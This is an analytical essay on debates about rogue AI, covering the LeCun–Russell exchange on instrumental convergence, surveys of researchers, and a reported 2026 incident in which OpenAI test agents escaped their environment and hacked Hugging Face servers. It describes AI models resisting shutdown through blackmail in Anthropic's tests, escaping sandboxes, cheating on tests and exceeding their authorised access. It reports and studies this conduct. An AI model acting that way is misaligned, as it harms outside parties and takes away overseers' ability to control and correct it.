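| Future of Life Institute, 2015 | $10 million | Research by other people, whom a panel selected |
| OpenAI, December 2015 to May 2017 | About $38 million | A founder's role, and later a majority stake and four of seven board seats, which he did not get |

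The gift to the institute, though small for a billionaire, is the best evidence in Musk's favour. It paid for work on the problem itself when very few people were funding any, and it did not give him a company to run.

Musk's funding of OpenAI is harder to interpret. He had talked of giving as much as a billion dollars, but he admitted in court that "in strict monetary terms" he had given $38 million, part of which was rent on a building that Neuralink also used. He said he had lost confidence in the team. An email from September 2017 partly supports him, because in it he refused to pay any more unless his partners committed to remaining a non-profit. But he had also sought control of OpenAI. *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that he testified his majority would have shrunk as new shareholders joined, and that OpenAI replied he had never guaranteed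 this. Musk later tried to merge OpenAI into Tesla.

Musk has never given up the chance to build AI, which is the sacrifice that would matter most. In March 2023 he signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. That same month he told Isaacson that he needed to concentrate on making AI safe, and added, "That's why I'm starting an AI company." When a lawyer asked why he had not set up the company, xAI, as a charity, he answered that "for-profit companies can be socially beneficial", according to Aaj News' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*. *Book review* points out that he has since merged xAI into a trillion-dollar conglomerate, although he used to warn against letting a big corporation control AI.

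*The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* may have influenced how Musk hoped to make xAI's systems safe. He wanted an AI that cared about understanding the universe, and thought it would probably preserve humanity because people are an interesting part of the universe. Isaacson found this familiar and traced it to the novel, Musk's favourite book as a troubled teenager, in which a supercomputer works out the answer to life, the universe and everything. Isaacson wonders whether the book was "perhaps too formative". The link is only his guess, but the plan is weak whatever inspired it, because an AI could find people interesting and still keep them captive, as scientists do with mice.

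## AI researchers who told the public not to fear the Terminator

In 2019 Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, and Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, argued in a Scientific American article called "Don't Fear the Terminator" that an AI would have no reason to threaten people. Musk, by contrast, hoped that an AI would spare people because it found them interesting. Zador and LeCun thought that films about dangerous AI had misled the public. LeCun was himself a leading builder of AI, and earlier that year he had shared the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

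### Intelligence without ambition

Their argument has five steps.

1. Intelligence is the ability to gain knowledge and skills and use them to reach a goal. It does not supply the goal.
2. In animals, natural selection supplied the goals. It favoured creatures that survived and reproduced, so even the simplest nervous systems have those aims built in.
3. Our ancestors were often violent primates, and intelligence helped them to dominate one another. That is why people confuse being clever with wanting power.
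4. AI systems did not go through natural selection, so they have no survival instinct.
5. An AI will therefore serve whatever goals people give it, and is unlikely to take over by accident.

Many people who fear AI accept the first step, including Bostrom, who argues in *Superintelligence* that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. Zador and LeCun support the third step with evidence from other intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, and female orangutans do not seek dominance, although the males of both species fight for mates. Zador and LeCun conclude that the urge to dominate has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence.

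The elephants show that a clever animal need not want power over others, but even a peaceful elephant runs from a hunter to stay alive. In the stories of HAL and Skynet, survival matters more than dominance. The fifth step also leaves out instrumental convergence, which does not depend on instinct.

Zador and LeCun thought AI could do harm. They expected people to use it in weapons, cited a prediction that 47 per cent of American jobs might eventually disappear, and imagined a third world war fought by superintelligent robots. They argued that those robots would "remain under our command" and that only humans would be to blame.

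### Fetching the coffee

LeCun posted the article on Facebook, and other researchers argued with him in the comments. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves the exchange, which The Next Web's *Why Facebook's AI guru isn't scared of killer robots* (2019) reported at the time. One commenter, Elliot Olds, used the example of a stock-trading AI to raise instrumental convergence, which Olds had never seen LeCun address directly.

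Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, described a toy Markov decision process, a mathematical model in which an agent chooses actions to get the highest expected reward. In his example, a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A human might switch it off on the way, and the robot has a button that switches off the human.

If the coffee is worth 1 point and the chance of a switch-off is *p*, a robot that leaves the human alone can expect 1 − *p* points, and one that presses the button gets 1. Pressing is therefore better whenever *p* is above zero. Russell gave the robot only the goal of getting coffee, with no hatred, ambition or survival instinct.

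Zador replied that attacking people is risky because they retaliate. If there is a chance *r* that they stop the robot after it presses the button, pressing is worth 1 − *r*, and the robot does better to leave the human alone whenever *r* is larger than *p*. He was right that a weak robot surrounded by capable humans would usually behave, but it would do so only as long as people could beat it. Zador added that an all-powerful robot would have gentler options, such as putting a force field around its off switch. Russell answered that a machine nobody can switch off is one of the things researchers are trying to avoid.

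LeCun said he understood the argument perfectly well but thought it applied only in a fantasy world. He argued that people clever enough to build a superintelligent machine would not be "unbelievably stupid" enough to give it an open-ended goal without safeguards. He wrote that cars without brakes would kill people too, but asked, "why would we be so stupid as to not include brakes?"

A brake in Russell's example would be a penalty, *c*, for harming anyone. Pressing the button is then worth 1 − *c*, so the robot leaves the human alone if *c* is larger than *p*. But the robot could still get its full point without harming anyone by locking the kitchen door so nobody can reach its switch, unless the builder also added a penalty for that. Richard Mallah, who joined the discussion, said there were too many such exceptions to add one by one, and that people had strong commercial reasons to sell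 AI before they had made it safe enough.

LeCun also argued that a robot sent to fetch coffee no longer needs to survive once it has delivered it. That is true of coffee, but a stock-picking program never finishes its task, because it can always make more money. He said builders could add new terms to a machine's goal when something went wrong. If that failed, he said, a second machine designed only to stop the first would always win, given similar computing power, because specialised machines beat general ones. He gave no evidence that this would hold in a fight, where the specialised machine would first have to notice that something was wrong. Bengio inferred from one of Russell's remarks that the defending machines would be armed and might have bad goals too.

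The best rejoinder came from Russell, who used LeCun's own example of sensible correction. LeCun had mentioned that Facebook, his employer, stopped choosing posts to maximise clicks several years earlier. Russell replied that this proved his point. Facebook's system was not very intelligent, but it was powerful because it reached billions of people every day, and competent engineers had given it the wrong goal. LeCun thought this unremarkable because the company had fixed the bad effects after they appeared.

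By then LeCun agreed that nobody can predict all the consequences of a goal, and that builders must therefore be able to change it. He doubted that anyone would accidentally build something both powerful enough to threaten humanity and impossible to correct. But the coffee argument applies to correcting a machine as well as to switching it off. A robot whose goal is to fetch coffee will fetch less of it if someone changes that goal to fetching tea, so it has a reason to prevent the change.

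Bengio, who acted as a kind of chairman, suggested that LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of solving the problem and Russell would not. Bengio made up the figure to illustrate the disagreement, but with eight billion people alive, a 0.1 per cent chance of killing everyone means eight million expected deaths.

### Would engineers be so foolish?

LeCun's remark about brakes makes the same claim as the fourth step of the familiarity argument, that builders will take adequate precautions, but it relies on their competence rather than on their having seen *The Terminator*. The psychologist Steven Pinker made a similar case in *Enlightenment Now* (2018). He thought the disaster scenarios required engineers brilliant enough to create an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to put it in charge of the world without testing it, and an AI clever enough to rewire brains but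 too dim to understand what its makers had meant. Pinker argued that engineers actually develop a technology gradually, test it and keep adjusting it for safety.

This fairly describes how engineers build lifts and airliners, but those industries learned much of what they know from accidents, and LeCun himself mentioned early jetliners that lost their wings. The method works when people survive the first failures. It also assumes that the engineers decide when the product is ready, but OpenAI rushed to release ChatGPT because of a false rumour about a competitor, which didn't require anyone involved to be stupid. Bengio raised a related objection in 2019, asking how anyone could guarantee that no single person would release a dangerous AI out of greed for power.

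In the other half of his argument, Pinker confuses understanding an instruction with caring about it. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the reasoning of an AI model made by Anthropic during a test in which a fictional company was about to wipe it. The model understood what was wrong with its plan, noting that using an employee's affair against him "could be considered blackmail". It decided to go ahead because being decommissioned would permanently end its ability to pursue its assigned goal, which is Russell's coffee argument almost word for word.

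### Where the four of them stand now

LeCun has not changed his mind about the danger. On Lex Fridman's podcast in March 2024, he compared AI to the turbojet, which engineers made safe through decades of refinement without first discovering a general theory of safety. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) breaks his argument into its premises. He expected machines to become as clever as a cat before they matched a person, which would leave time to add safeguards at each stage, and he expected good AI systems to help defeat bad ones.

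LeCun said that builders could give the kind of AI he favours firm rules such as "obey humans", but that large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude, "are not controllable in this way". Companies have been racing to build these models. This doesn't alarm him, because he thinks they will never lead to superintelligence, and at the end of 2025 he left Meta, Facebook's parent company, to start a company based on a different approach. But if he is wrong about how far language models can go, his own account implies that the industry has been building AI without the brakes he asked about.

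Russell's view has also changed little. He still wants builders to stop giving machines fixed goals. A robot that is unsure what people want has a reason to let them switch it off, because their trying to do so is evidence that it is doing something wrong. He signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause, and Musk's lawyers called him as their expert on AI three years later. Zador conceded in 2019 that giving machines the right values was an important, unsolved problem, and that "killer robots" might serve as a metaphor for other frightening possibilities. He does not seem to have conceded more since.

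Bengio's view changed the most. In 2019 he had agreed with LeCun that the real problem was "quite different from the terminator scenarios" in the media. He thought research was worth starting, but saw reasons to believe such machines would not arrive soon. By his own account, ChatGPT changed his mind. When it came out in November 2022, it could do far more than he had expected, and he began to worry about the world his children and grandchild would live in. He signed the pause letter in March 2023, and that June he debated LeCun in Toronto, arguing that AI research posed an existential threat. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit that is trying to build an AI that explains the world without pursuing goals of its own.

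Bengio did more than say the danger was real; he reorganised his working life around it. He already knew about the Terminator. He had also known the coffee argument since at least 2019, and had summarised it better than anyone else in the thread. But he had no reason to think it would matter soon until he saw a working machine.

### What researchers say they worry about

The largest survey of what the rest of the field thinks, beyond these four famous scientists, comes from University College London. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) emailed 99,516 people who had recently written papers on AI, and analysed 4,260 responses from June and July 2024. They compared the results with 2023 surveys of the British public.

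The researchers were much more hopeful about AI than the public. Eighty-seven per cent thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, compared with 57 per cent of the public. Nine per cent thought the risks were greater, compared with 28 per cent of the public. But when the two groups picked harms from a list, they agreed on the top three: disinformation, the use of people's data without consent, and cybercrime.

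O'Donovan and colleagues also asked an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3.4 per cent of the answers concerned existential risk. The researchers see this as a corrective to the attention extinction gets in the media and policy. The result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the whole field is privately terrified.

The figure is less dramatic beside those for other worries, though, since none of them was common. Malicious use came first with 10.6 per cent, followed by misuse (9.9), misinformation (8.8) and lost jobs (7.1). Four per cent worried about keeping AI aligned with human values or under control, and 1 per cent about people losing power to it. One answer could count under several headings, so at most about 8 per cent raised something close to a rogue AI.

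Other surveys have asked researchers for probabilities and found much more concern. The best known, by Katja Grace and colleagues, surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023. O'Donovan and colleagues describe two more, one of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) and one of 2,352 AI scientists by Luye Bao and colleagues.

| Survey | Sample | Question | Result |
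|---|---|---|---|
| O'Donovan and colleagues | 4,260 authors of AI papers | "What one thing most worries you about AI?" | 3.4% named existential risk |
| Grace and colleagues | 2,778 authors at major conferences and journals | How likely are AI advances to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment"? | Median answer 5% |
| AAAI | 475 members | Will scaling up current approaches produce general AI? | 76% said unlikely or very unlikely |
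| Bao and colleagues | 2,352 AI scientists | Several questions on AI's risks and benefits | 41% saw both as high, against 21% of the public |

In Grace's survey, between 38 and 51 per cent of researchers, depending on the question, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. This is consistent with the 3.4 per cent, because a researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5 per cent and considers a flood of fake news certain can sensibly name fake news as the bigger worry. The American public's answers about extinction also depended on the question.

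O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking researchers for a probability treats them as if they could see the future, and hides how unsure they are. They also point out that the organisation behind the survey focuses on existential risk. Other evidence also suggests that the numbers are unreliable. When Grace and colleagues asked a different group about extinction caused by "human inability to control" advanced AI, the median was higher, at 10 per cent. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all the ways together. Perhaps the phrase brought to mind a particular story, which could have come from a film or a colleague's paper, but we can't tell which from the survey.

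The open question has the opposite weakness, because it records only what respondents think of first. A better survey would ask researchers whether they think a rogue AI is possible, how sure they are and what they would give up to prevent one. It would also need to be more recent, since O'Donovan's respondents answered ten months before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, which resorted to blackmail in tests.

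Most of the respondents also did not build the most advanced systems. Seventy-seven per cent worked in universities or research organisations. Those in companies were more likely to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks. Still, two-thirds of all respondents agreed that the people who create AI systems should be responsible for the systems' real-world effects, which is a stricter standard for builders than holding users responsible.

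### Where the disagreement lies

If researchers know the same films and much of the same science, they must disagree about something else. Koçak and colleagues tried to find out what by analysing nearly all of the first 493 episodes of Fridman's podcast, from April 2018 to March 2026. They used three language models together to identify each guest's conclusions about AI and the premises behind them. Two doctoral students checked a sample of 200 chains of reasoning and accepted 196 without reservation. An earlier version of the study appeared in December 2025.

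The guests reached 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 106 were pessimistic and 87 optimistic. The models compared each pessimistic conclusion with each optimistic one to find the first premise on which they differed. That premise was a causal claim in 40 per cent of cases, a forecast in 26 per cent, a claim about present facts in 19 per cent and a value judgement in only 11 per cent. Musk's quarrel with Page, who didn't see why a machine takeover would be bad, was over values and therefore unusual.

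LeCun's dispute with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control a superintelligence for ever, comes down to three questions that don't depend on whether machines have instincts. The first is whether AI will improve slowly enough for safeguards to keep up. The second is whether good systems can repair the damage done by bad ones. The third is whether the usual pattern in technology, in which people find countermeasures after something goes wrong, applies to a disaster that nobody survives.

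Two guests argued that after a century of stories about robot takeovers, people see a takeover as the logical next step, and that public alarm comes from culture rather than a rational assessment of the danger. This may well be true of some people, including a few of the students in Budapest. But it explains only why they believe in the danger, and Russell's argument that a robot would press the button doesn't depend on fiction.

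The argument was also rare. Five guests used Zador and LeCun's point that AI lacks evolved drives, and ten said there was no credible path to superintelligence soon. Among the pessimists, twelve described a powerful AI with the wrong goals, and four described a hostile uprising like that of Skynet or Frankenstein's creature. So more guests argued along the lines of the films than blamed the films. Not all of them were scientists, as they included Alex Garland, who wrote and directed *Ex Machina*.

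### Attentive or dismissive

Some researchers mention science fiction films when they play down the danger of rogue AI. One respondent to O'Donovan's survey was "not worried about super intelligent gone-rogue AI itself", citing HAL and Skynet, but feared how people would use much stupider systems. Another complained that the public treats AI as evil, "as if we lived in a sci-fi movie", and said people should understand it about as well as they understand a washing machine. More of the researchers surveyed named the public's poor understanding of AI as their main worry (5.4 per cent) than named existential risk.

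The films seem to have supplied an easier argument to refute. This effect is subtler and milder than leading people to dismiss a warning because it resembles a film. The first respondent gave a reason, as did Zador and LeCun, and nobody in the Facebook thread said that Russell must be wrong because he sounded like a film.

Russell had complained about this before the article came out. In a *Vanity Fair* interview, which LeCun quoted in the thread, Russell said people had explained to LeCun "in very simple terms" why a machine would protect itself without any instinct to do so. Yet "Don't Fear the Terminator" begins with HAL and Skynet, describes the worry as one about "power-hungry robots", and never mentions the coffee argument. It answers the version in which machines crave power, which may have been chosen because the article was for the public, who know that version best. But readers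 would have come away thinking it was the only version of the worry.

Zador and LeCun also used science fiction when it helped them. They credited Asimov with recognising that people can choose a machine's goals, and cited his first law of robotics. Many of Asimov's plots involve robots that obey his laws and still cause trouble. Kitzinger found the same double standard among the scientists she interviewed.

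There is little sign that the films made anyone in this dispute more careful. Russell argued from mathematics, and Bengio changed his mind because of a chatbot. All four men presumably knew the story of Skynet equally well, so it can't explain why they disagreed. A survey could test whether researchers who grew up on such films are more cautious than other researchers, but neither O'Donovan nor Grace asked about the films.

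### Rogue-AI stories as training data

Zador and LeCun overlooked a way for a machine to acquire a survival instinct without evolving one. A language model learns by predicting the next words in text written mostly by people, who did evolve. The text includes their diaries and quarrels, and a century of stories in which a computer refuses to be switched off. The model's developer then trains it to play a helpful assistant. If that training doesn't cover a situation, the model may draw on how AIs behave in stories.

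Anthropic thinks fiction about dangerous AI influenced its own models. In one test, a model working through a company's emails learns that an employee called Kyle is about to wipe it and that he is having an affair. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail up to 96 per cent of the time. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that the model treated the emails as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it in the usual way. They write that it "most likely" learned what to expect of an AI from science fiction. In a public statement quoted in *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"*, the company more broadly blamed "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation".

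Their evidence is suggestive. The model behaved worse when the AI in a scenario had a name other than Claude, perhaps because it was then playing a different character. The researchers also trained new versions of the model on stories, written by a language model, in which an AI behaves well. The stories had nothing to do with blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations. Training on these stories and on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent.

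Good stories improve a model's behaviour, but this does not prove that bad ones caused the misbehaviour. In a different set of tests, the researchers trained a model on conversations in which a user asks for advice about an ethical problem, and misbehaviour also fell, from 22 per cent to about 1 per cent. Anthropic has some interest in the explanation, since blaming science fiction is more comfortable for a company than blaming its own training. However, its researchers blame both. Their safety training at the time consisted almost entirely of chat and did not prepare the model to act on its own.

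A controlled experiment gives firmer evidence. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four small language models from scratch, varying only the text about AI in the training data. They then tested the models on thousands of scenarios, each with a safe action and a harmful one that would help the AI gain power or avoid shutdown.

| What the model read about AI | Harmful choices | On topics with no specially written documents |
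|---|---|---|
| Ordinary internet text | 45% | 40% |
| The same, with most mentions of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Removing text about AI made the models safer, so ordinary text about AI does seem to do some harm. Adding more bad examples had surprisingly little effect. It raised the rate of harmful choices by six points, to 51 per cent, and did not raise it at all on the topics in the last column. A model that answered at random would choose the harmful action half the time, so 51 per cent does not show a consistent preference for harm. More surprisingly, after all four models had gone through the same safety training, the one trained on extra bad examples behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model may need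 to learn what bad behaviour looks like before anyone can train it out.

The experiment can't separate the effect of films from that of other writing about AI. The filter removed passages about HAL, news reports and research papers, and the added documents included film plots, lecture notes and textbook chapters. Some of the harmful material may therefore be warnings from safety researchers, who describe in detail how an AI might deceive its makers. People can publish such warnings and still train a safe model, because adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. Adding them lowered the models' scores on tests of ability by at most four percentage points.

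Anthropic has drawn a similar conclusion in its account of the *persona selection model*, which compares a language model to an actor who can play many characters, including the assistant. The company says that being an AI comes with "concerning baggage", naming HAL and the Terminator, and proposes that developers add better role models to the training data. Screenwriters have had the same idea for human audiences, but a company can add as many hopeful stories as it likes to a model's training data.

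Changing how fiction portrays robots may not be enough, however. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes an experiment from September in which researchers trained models on short stories about people. In some stories, a helpful character starts talking about bees whenever somebody tells them not to do something. The assistant then did the same in ordinary conversations unrelated to stories. When helpful characters in the stories turned harmful after an insult, so did the assistant. The characters were human, so a model could learn to take revenge from a novel with no machines in it.

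Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test, but Kutasov and colleagues warn against reading too much into it, since their tests can't rule out harmful behaviour in untested situations. They also don't claim that stories would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewards cheating. In 2019, Russell complained of the same problem at Facebook, where he said the engineers had rewarded the wrong thing and the system had produced it.

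## "Skynet Day": the OpenAI incident of July 2026

Russell's complaint about Facebook applied even more to OpenAI seven years later. In July 2026, OpenAI was using a set of exercises to test how well some of its models could break into computers. Without being told to, some of the models left their restricted environment, reached the internet and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts other people's AI models and data, to look for the answers to the test.

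The incident is the clearest public case so far of a rogue AI outside fiction. The models acted against the wishes of the people responsible for them, though it is less clear that they were hard to stop. OpenAI began shutting down the tests the same day an alert went off, but the models had broken into Hugging Face more than a week earlier.

### How the day got its name

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose AI had carried it out. OpenAI worked out four days later that the models were its own, and said so publicly on 21 July. On 26 July, Kellman and Bahr (2026) called "Skynet Day" "the new shorthand for July 22, 2026" in their Associated Press story *James Cameron tried to warn us*. They did not say who coined the term, and their story may have spread it as much as anything else did.

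"Skynet Day" refers to 22 July, the day after OpenAI's announcement, when people were reading the news. An AI-generated summary in OECD's *Rogue AI System Hacks Startup, Triggering 'Skynet Day' Fears* (2026) gave 22 July as the date of the break-in itself. The entry is part of a public monitor of AI incidents, so a nickname taken from a film has probably already led to a wrong date in a reference work.

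Kellman and Bahr compared the escape to the alien queen in *Aliens* learning to use a lift, the velociraptors in *Jurassic Park* opening a door, and HAL reading the astronauts' lips. The alien queen and the velociraptors are better comparisons than Skynet, which never had to escape because the military had connected it to everything. *Ex Machina*, which the article mentions only in passing, is closer still, because Ava escapes using the cunning that Nathan is testing. In *WarGames*, a computer playing a game tries to launch real missiles, much as OpenAI's models attacked a real company to pass a test. The day was presumably named after Skynet instead of either film because more people would understand the reference.

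Kellman and Bahr asked, "Have we learned nothing since then?", treating the films as lessons. But they also doubted that Cameron had meant *The Terminator* as a warning, and repeated the legend that the idea came to him in a fever dream. Two months later, on NPR, Rivers and colleagues gave film-makers more credit, with "Hollywood saw it coming" in their title. But Hollywood had also shown a robot coming to life after being struck by lightning, and after a century of such stories, some scene was bound to resemble whatever happened first.

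A reporter for Fortune (2026) carried Hugging Face's 23-page account of the break-in onto an underground train and thought of it as "my strange, stapled sci-fi novel". The Week once published a piece mocking the "Terminator scenario", but its *Rogue AI* (2026) asked "Have we lost control?" and said that OpenAI's technology had "a mind of its own". These journalists compared a real event to science fiction to convey how startling it was, whereas people used to make that comparison to laugh at warnings.

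The Skynet label can still blur the difference between AI that its owners can't control and AI that they use in alarming ways. Kellman and Bahr also discussed Lavender, an Israeli military system that ranks people from 0 to 100 by how likely they are to be militants, and quoted a Reddit user who said Skynet was here and had "a pleasant name". Lavender may be more alarming than anything OpenAI's models did, but it does what its owners want. The worry is how people use it, and better control of AI would not remove that worry.

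### What matched the film and what did not

| | Skynet in the first two films | OpenAI's models in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Running America's nuclear defences | Passing a test of hacking ability |
| Reason for acting | A perceived threat, then its own survival | Finding the answers |
| What the victims knew | Not who had started the war | Not whose AI had attacked them |
| Self-awareness | The turning point of the story | No part of OpenAI's explanation |
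| Unity | A single mind | Many agents that sometimes disagreed |
| Stopping it | The operators tried and failed | OpenAI succeeded once it had noticed |
| Harm | Three billion deaths | The theft of some private data |

OpenAI (2026) wrote in its first announcement that its models had gone to "extreme lengths to achieve a rather narrow testing goal". Unlike Skynet, they had no concern for survival, as far as the company has reported.

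OpenAI published a fuller account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on 26 August. The 898 exercises included 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved, and 93 per cent of the exercises that the agents discussed with one another were among those 198. The agents rarely gave up on an exercise that looked impossible, and some tried increasingly risky methods instead. Most already had the right answer but believed that the marking would also check how they had reached it. It did not, so the break-in did not raise their scores.

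Some agents also set aside their own exercises and began collecting access and information that might be useful to the group. Instrumental convergence predicts this behavior, but it also predicts attempts to avoid shutdown, which do not appear in OpenAI's account.

The agents disagreed with one another, which Skynet's parts never do in the films. Some saw what the others were doing and left, one of them reasoning that it was "clearly unethical. We won't." Another hesitated because the test did not cover attacks on outside companies, then went ahead when a fellow agent posted "GO". The refusals are mildly encouraging about how OpenAI had trained its models, but they did not prevent the break-in, because other agents carried on.

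The incident answers LeCun's question about why anybody would leave out the brakes. OpenAI had built safeguards but did not use them in this test, partly because it wanted to measure what the models could do at full strength. The company later found that its usual monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. Some employees had noticed early signs of the behaviour in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July did not know about them or did not grasp what they meant. OpenAI had about six weeks' notice, whereas Miles Dyson gets none in *Terminator 2*.

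### How builders and sceptics read the same facts

Logan Graham, who leads a team at Anthropic that tests models for dangerous abilities, posted that he had told his colleagues to "remember this moment" as "the first true AI safety incident". Graham works for a competitor, but OpenAI came to describe the incident in much the same way. In July it called the break-in an "unprecedented cyber incident", and the main lesson it drew was that security had to keep up with models' abilities. In August it called the episode a "warning shot" and wrote that current models made loss of control possible. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, published a separate investigation the same day, which would have made a milder account harder to defend.

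Sam Altman sounded much more cheerful. On 25 July, four days after his company's announcement, he told a podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity" and that he expected it to be "awesome for the world" (Riemer and Peter, 2026, *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI*). The singularity is the point at which AI can improve itself and progress becomes very fast. Someone who heard only the podcast would not have guessed that his company had just lost control of a test. According to Zahn (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*, Altman appeared to be rebuking people who worried about the singularity. In 2015 he had called such machines probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. He may have changed his mind, or may still believe that the danger and the benefits are both enormous.

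Riemer and Peter, of the University of Sydney, rejected Sam Altman's claim about the singularity. An expert quoted in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) also rejected the claim and did not think the break-in proved it. They have a point, because a model can be good at breaking into computers without being able to design a better model. But doubts about the singularity are not a reason to doubt that the models escaped.

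Others treated the incident as a computer security problem. The programmer Simon Willison thought it was the strongest evidence yet that unequal access to AI models was making software harder to protect. Hugging Face, whose business is hosting open models, had used such models to investigate the attack. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, said the incident proved "a point we've long believed", that AI safety needs openness and broad access. Delangue may be right that defenders need good tools, but the same access would help anyone who wanted to repeat the attack deliberately.

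### Polls before and after

Americans were worried about AI after July 2026, but there is little evidence that the July incident caused their worry. Quinnipiac University pollsters asked in March and September whether AI would do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. In September, 53 per cent expected more harm, little changed from March. The September poll also found that 73 per cent were concerned about human survival, but there is no March figure to compare this with.

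*Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* (Lange, 2026) describes a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September. Thirty-nine per cent thought AI was having a negative effect on society, the highest figure since the pollsters began asking in March. The August figure was 36 per cent, but chance can produce a gap of nearly four points between two polls of that size. The August poll also came after the break-in, so any real rise between the two polls would more likely reflect the resignations and warnings of September.

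People may have reacted to the incident without changing their answers to these questions. A model that steals test answers from a company most people had never heard of does not affect anybody's daily life. Caroline Orr Bueno, a behavioural scientist whom Newswav quoted before the incident, thought AI leaders were out of touch if they believed "fears of skynet" were the main cause of hostility to AI. She said most people were far more concerned about their pay and utility bills.

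By autumn, most poll respondents wanted AI to advance more slowly. Fifty-five per cent of Lange's respondents thought a slowdown would be good, and 13 per cent thought it would be bad. In an October AP-NORC poll published by Fortune, 64 per cent said AI was developing too fast, and about eight in ten wanted humans to keep control of it. AI companies may have influenced some respondents, since 69 per cent of Lange's had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown.

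### What OpenAI gave up

The companies were saying the danger was real when they called for a slowdown. OpenAI's conduct after the incident is better evidence that it believed this, because some of what it did was expensive.

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the models it was preparing for release. In this stage of training, a model tries things and its developer rewards the results. OpenAI had found that the process had rewarded some of the cheating that later escalated. The company moved staff to safety work, and in late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. It also began to require monitoring of its most capable models during reinforcement learning and testing. When the most serious alert goes off, staff are supposed to pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI wrote that these measures came at "significant cost"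 but gave no figure.

In September, OpenAI also dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do.

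Both decisions reach the third level of seriousness, accepting a cost. They are also evidence that OpenAI believed in the danger, because a company that saw it only as good publicity could have issued the warnings and still released the model. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* covered the release of GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so OpenAI gave up weeks of sales but kept the product line. Releasing the newer model was appropriate if it was safer. An outsider would need to see both models' alignment test results to know whether OpenAI kept the same standard while it was losing time to its competitors.

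The rest of the industry kept going too. Anthropic's researchers had given some of the starkest warnings, yet the company disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, in a November securities filing (Fortune, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Its leaders may still be sincere. Like Musk, they could believe that someone will build the technology anyway and that they would be more careful. But these commitments to suppliers will make it harder for the company to stop.

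### A limit on how capable AI may become

On 30 November, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed that the laboratories agree on limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. A limit would rise only after a company showed that its safeguards were adequate. The Next Web described the plan in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The two men said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

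Their suggested measure, perplexity, came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. It shows how well a model predicts text. If a model typically gives a one-in-ten chance to the word that actually comes next, its perplexity is about 10. Better models have lower perplexity, so an agreement could bar anyone from going below a set level without further proof of safety.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also thought such a limit would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model better at carrying out tasks without making it much better at predicting text. Given what OpenAI had found about the July models,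 this objection is serious, because a rule meant to prevent another Skynet Day could encourage more of the training that contributed to the first.

So far the proposal has reached only the first level. Altman and Brockman said the danger was real and described a sacrifice they would make if others made it too. The offer may be sincere, since a company that stops alone may lose customers to a less careful rival, but it requires nothing of them until somebody agrees. Kaplan gave up slightly more by publishing numbers that competitors could study, but he did not commit Anthropic to a limit either. His criticism is useful only if the two companies find a better measure, and by early December they had had only a few days to do so.

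### Films, the incident, regulators or money

Familiarity with films is the weakest explanation for these decisions. OpenAI's employees knew the story of Skynet just as well in June, when the company was running powerful models without its usual monitoring, as they did in August, when it made monitoring compulsory, so knowing the story cannot explain the change. The films might have made the incident easier to grasp once it had happened, but OpenAI's account covers training, monitoring and missed reports, and does not mention the films.

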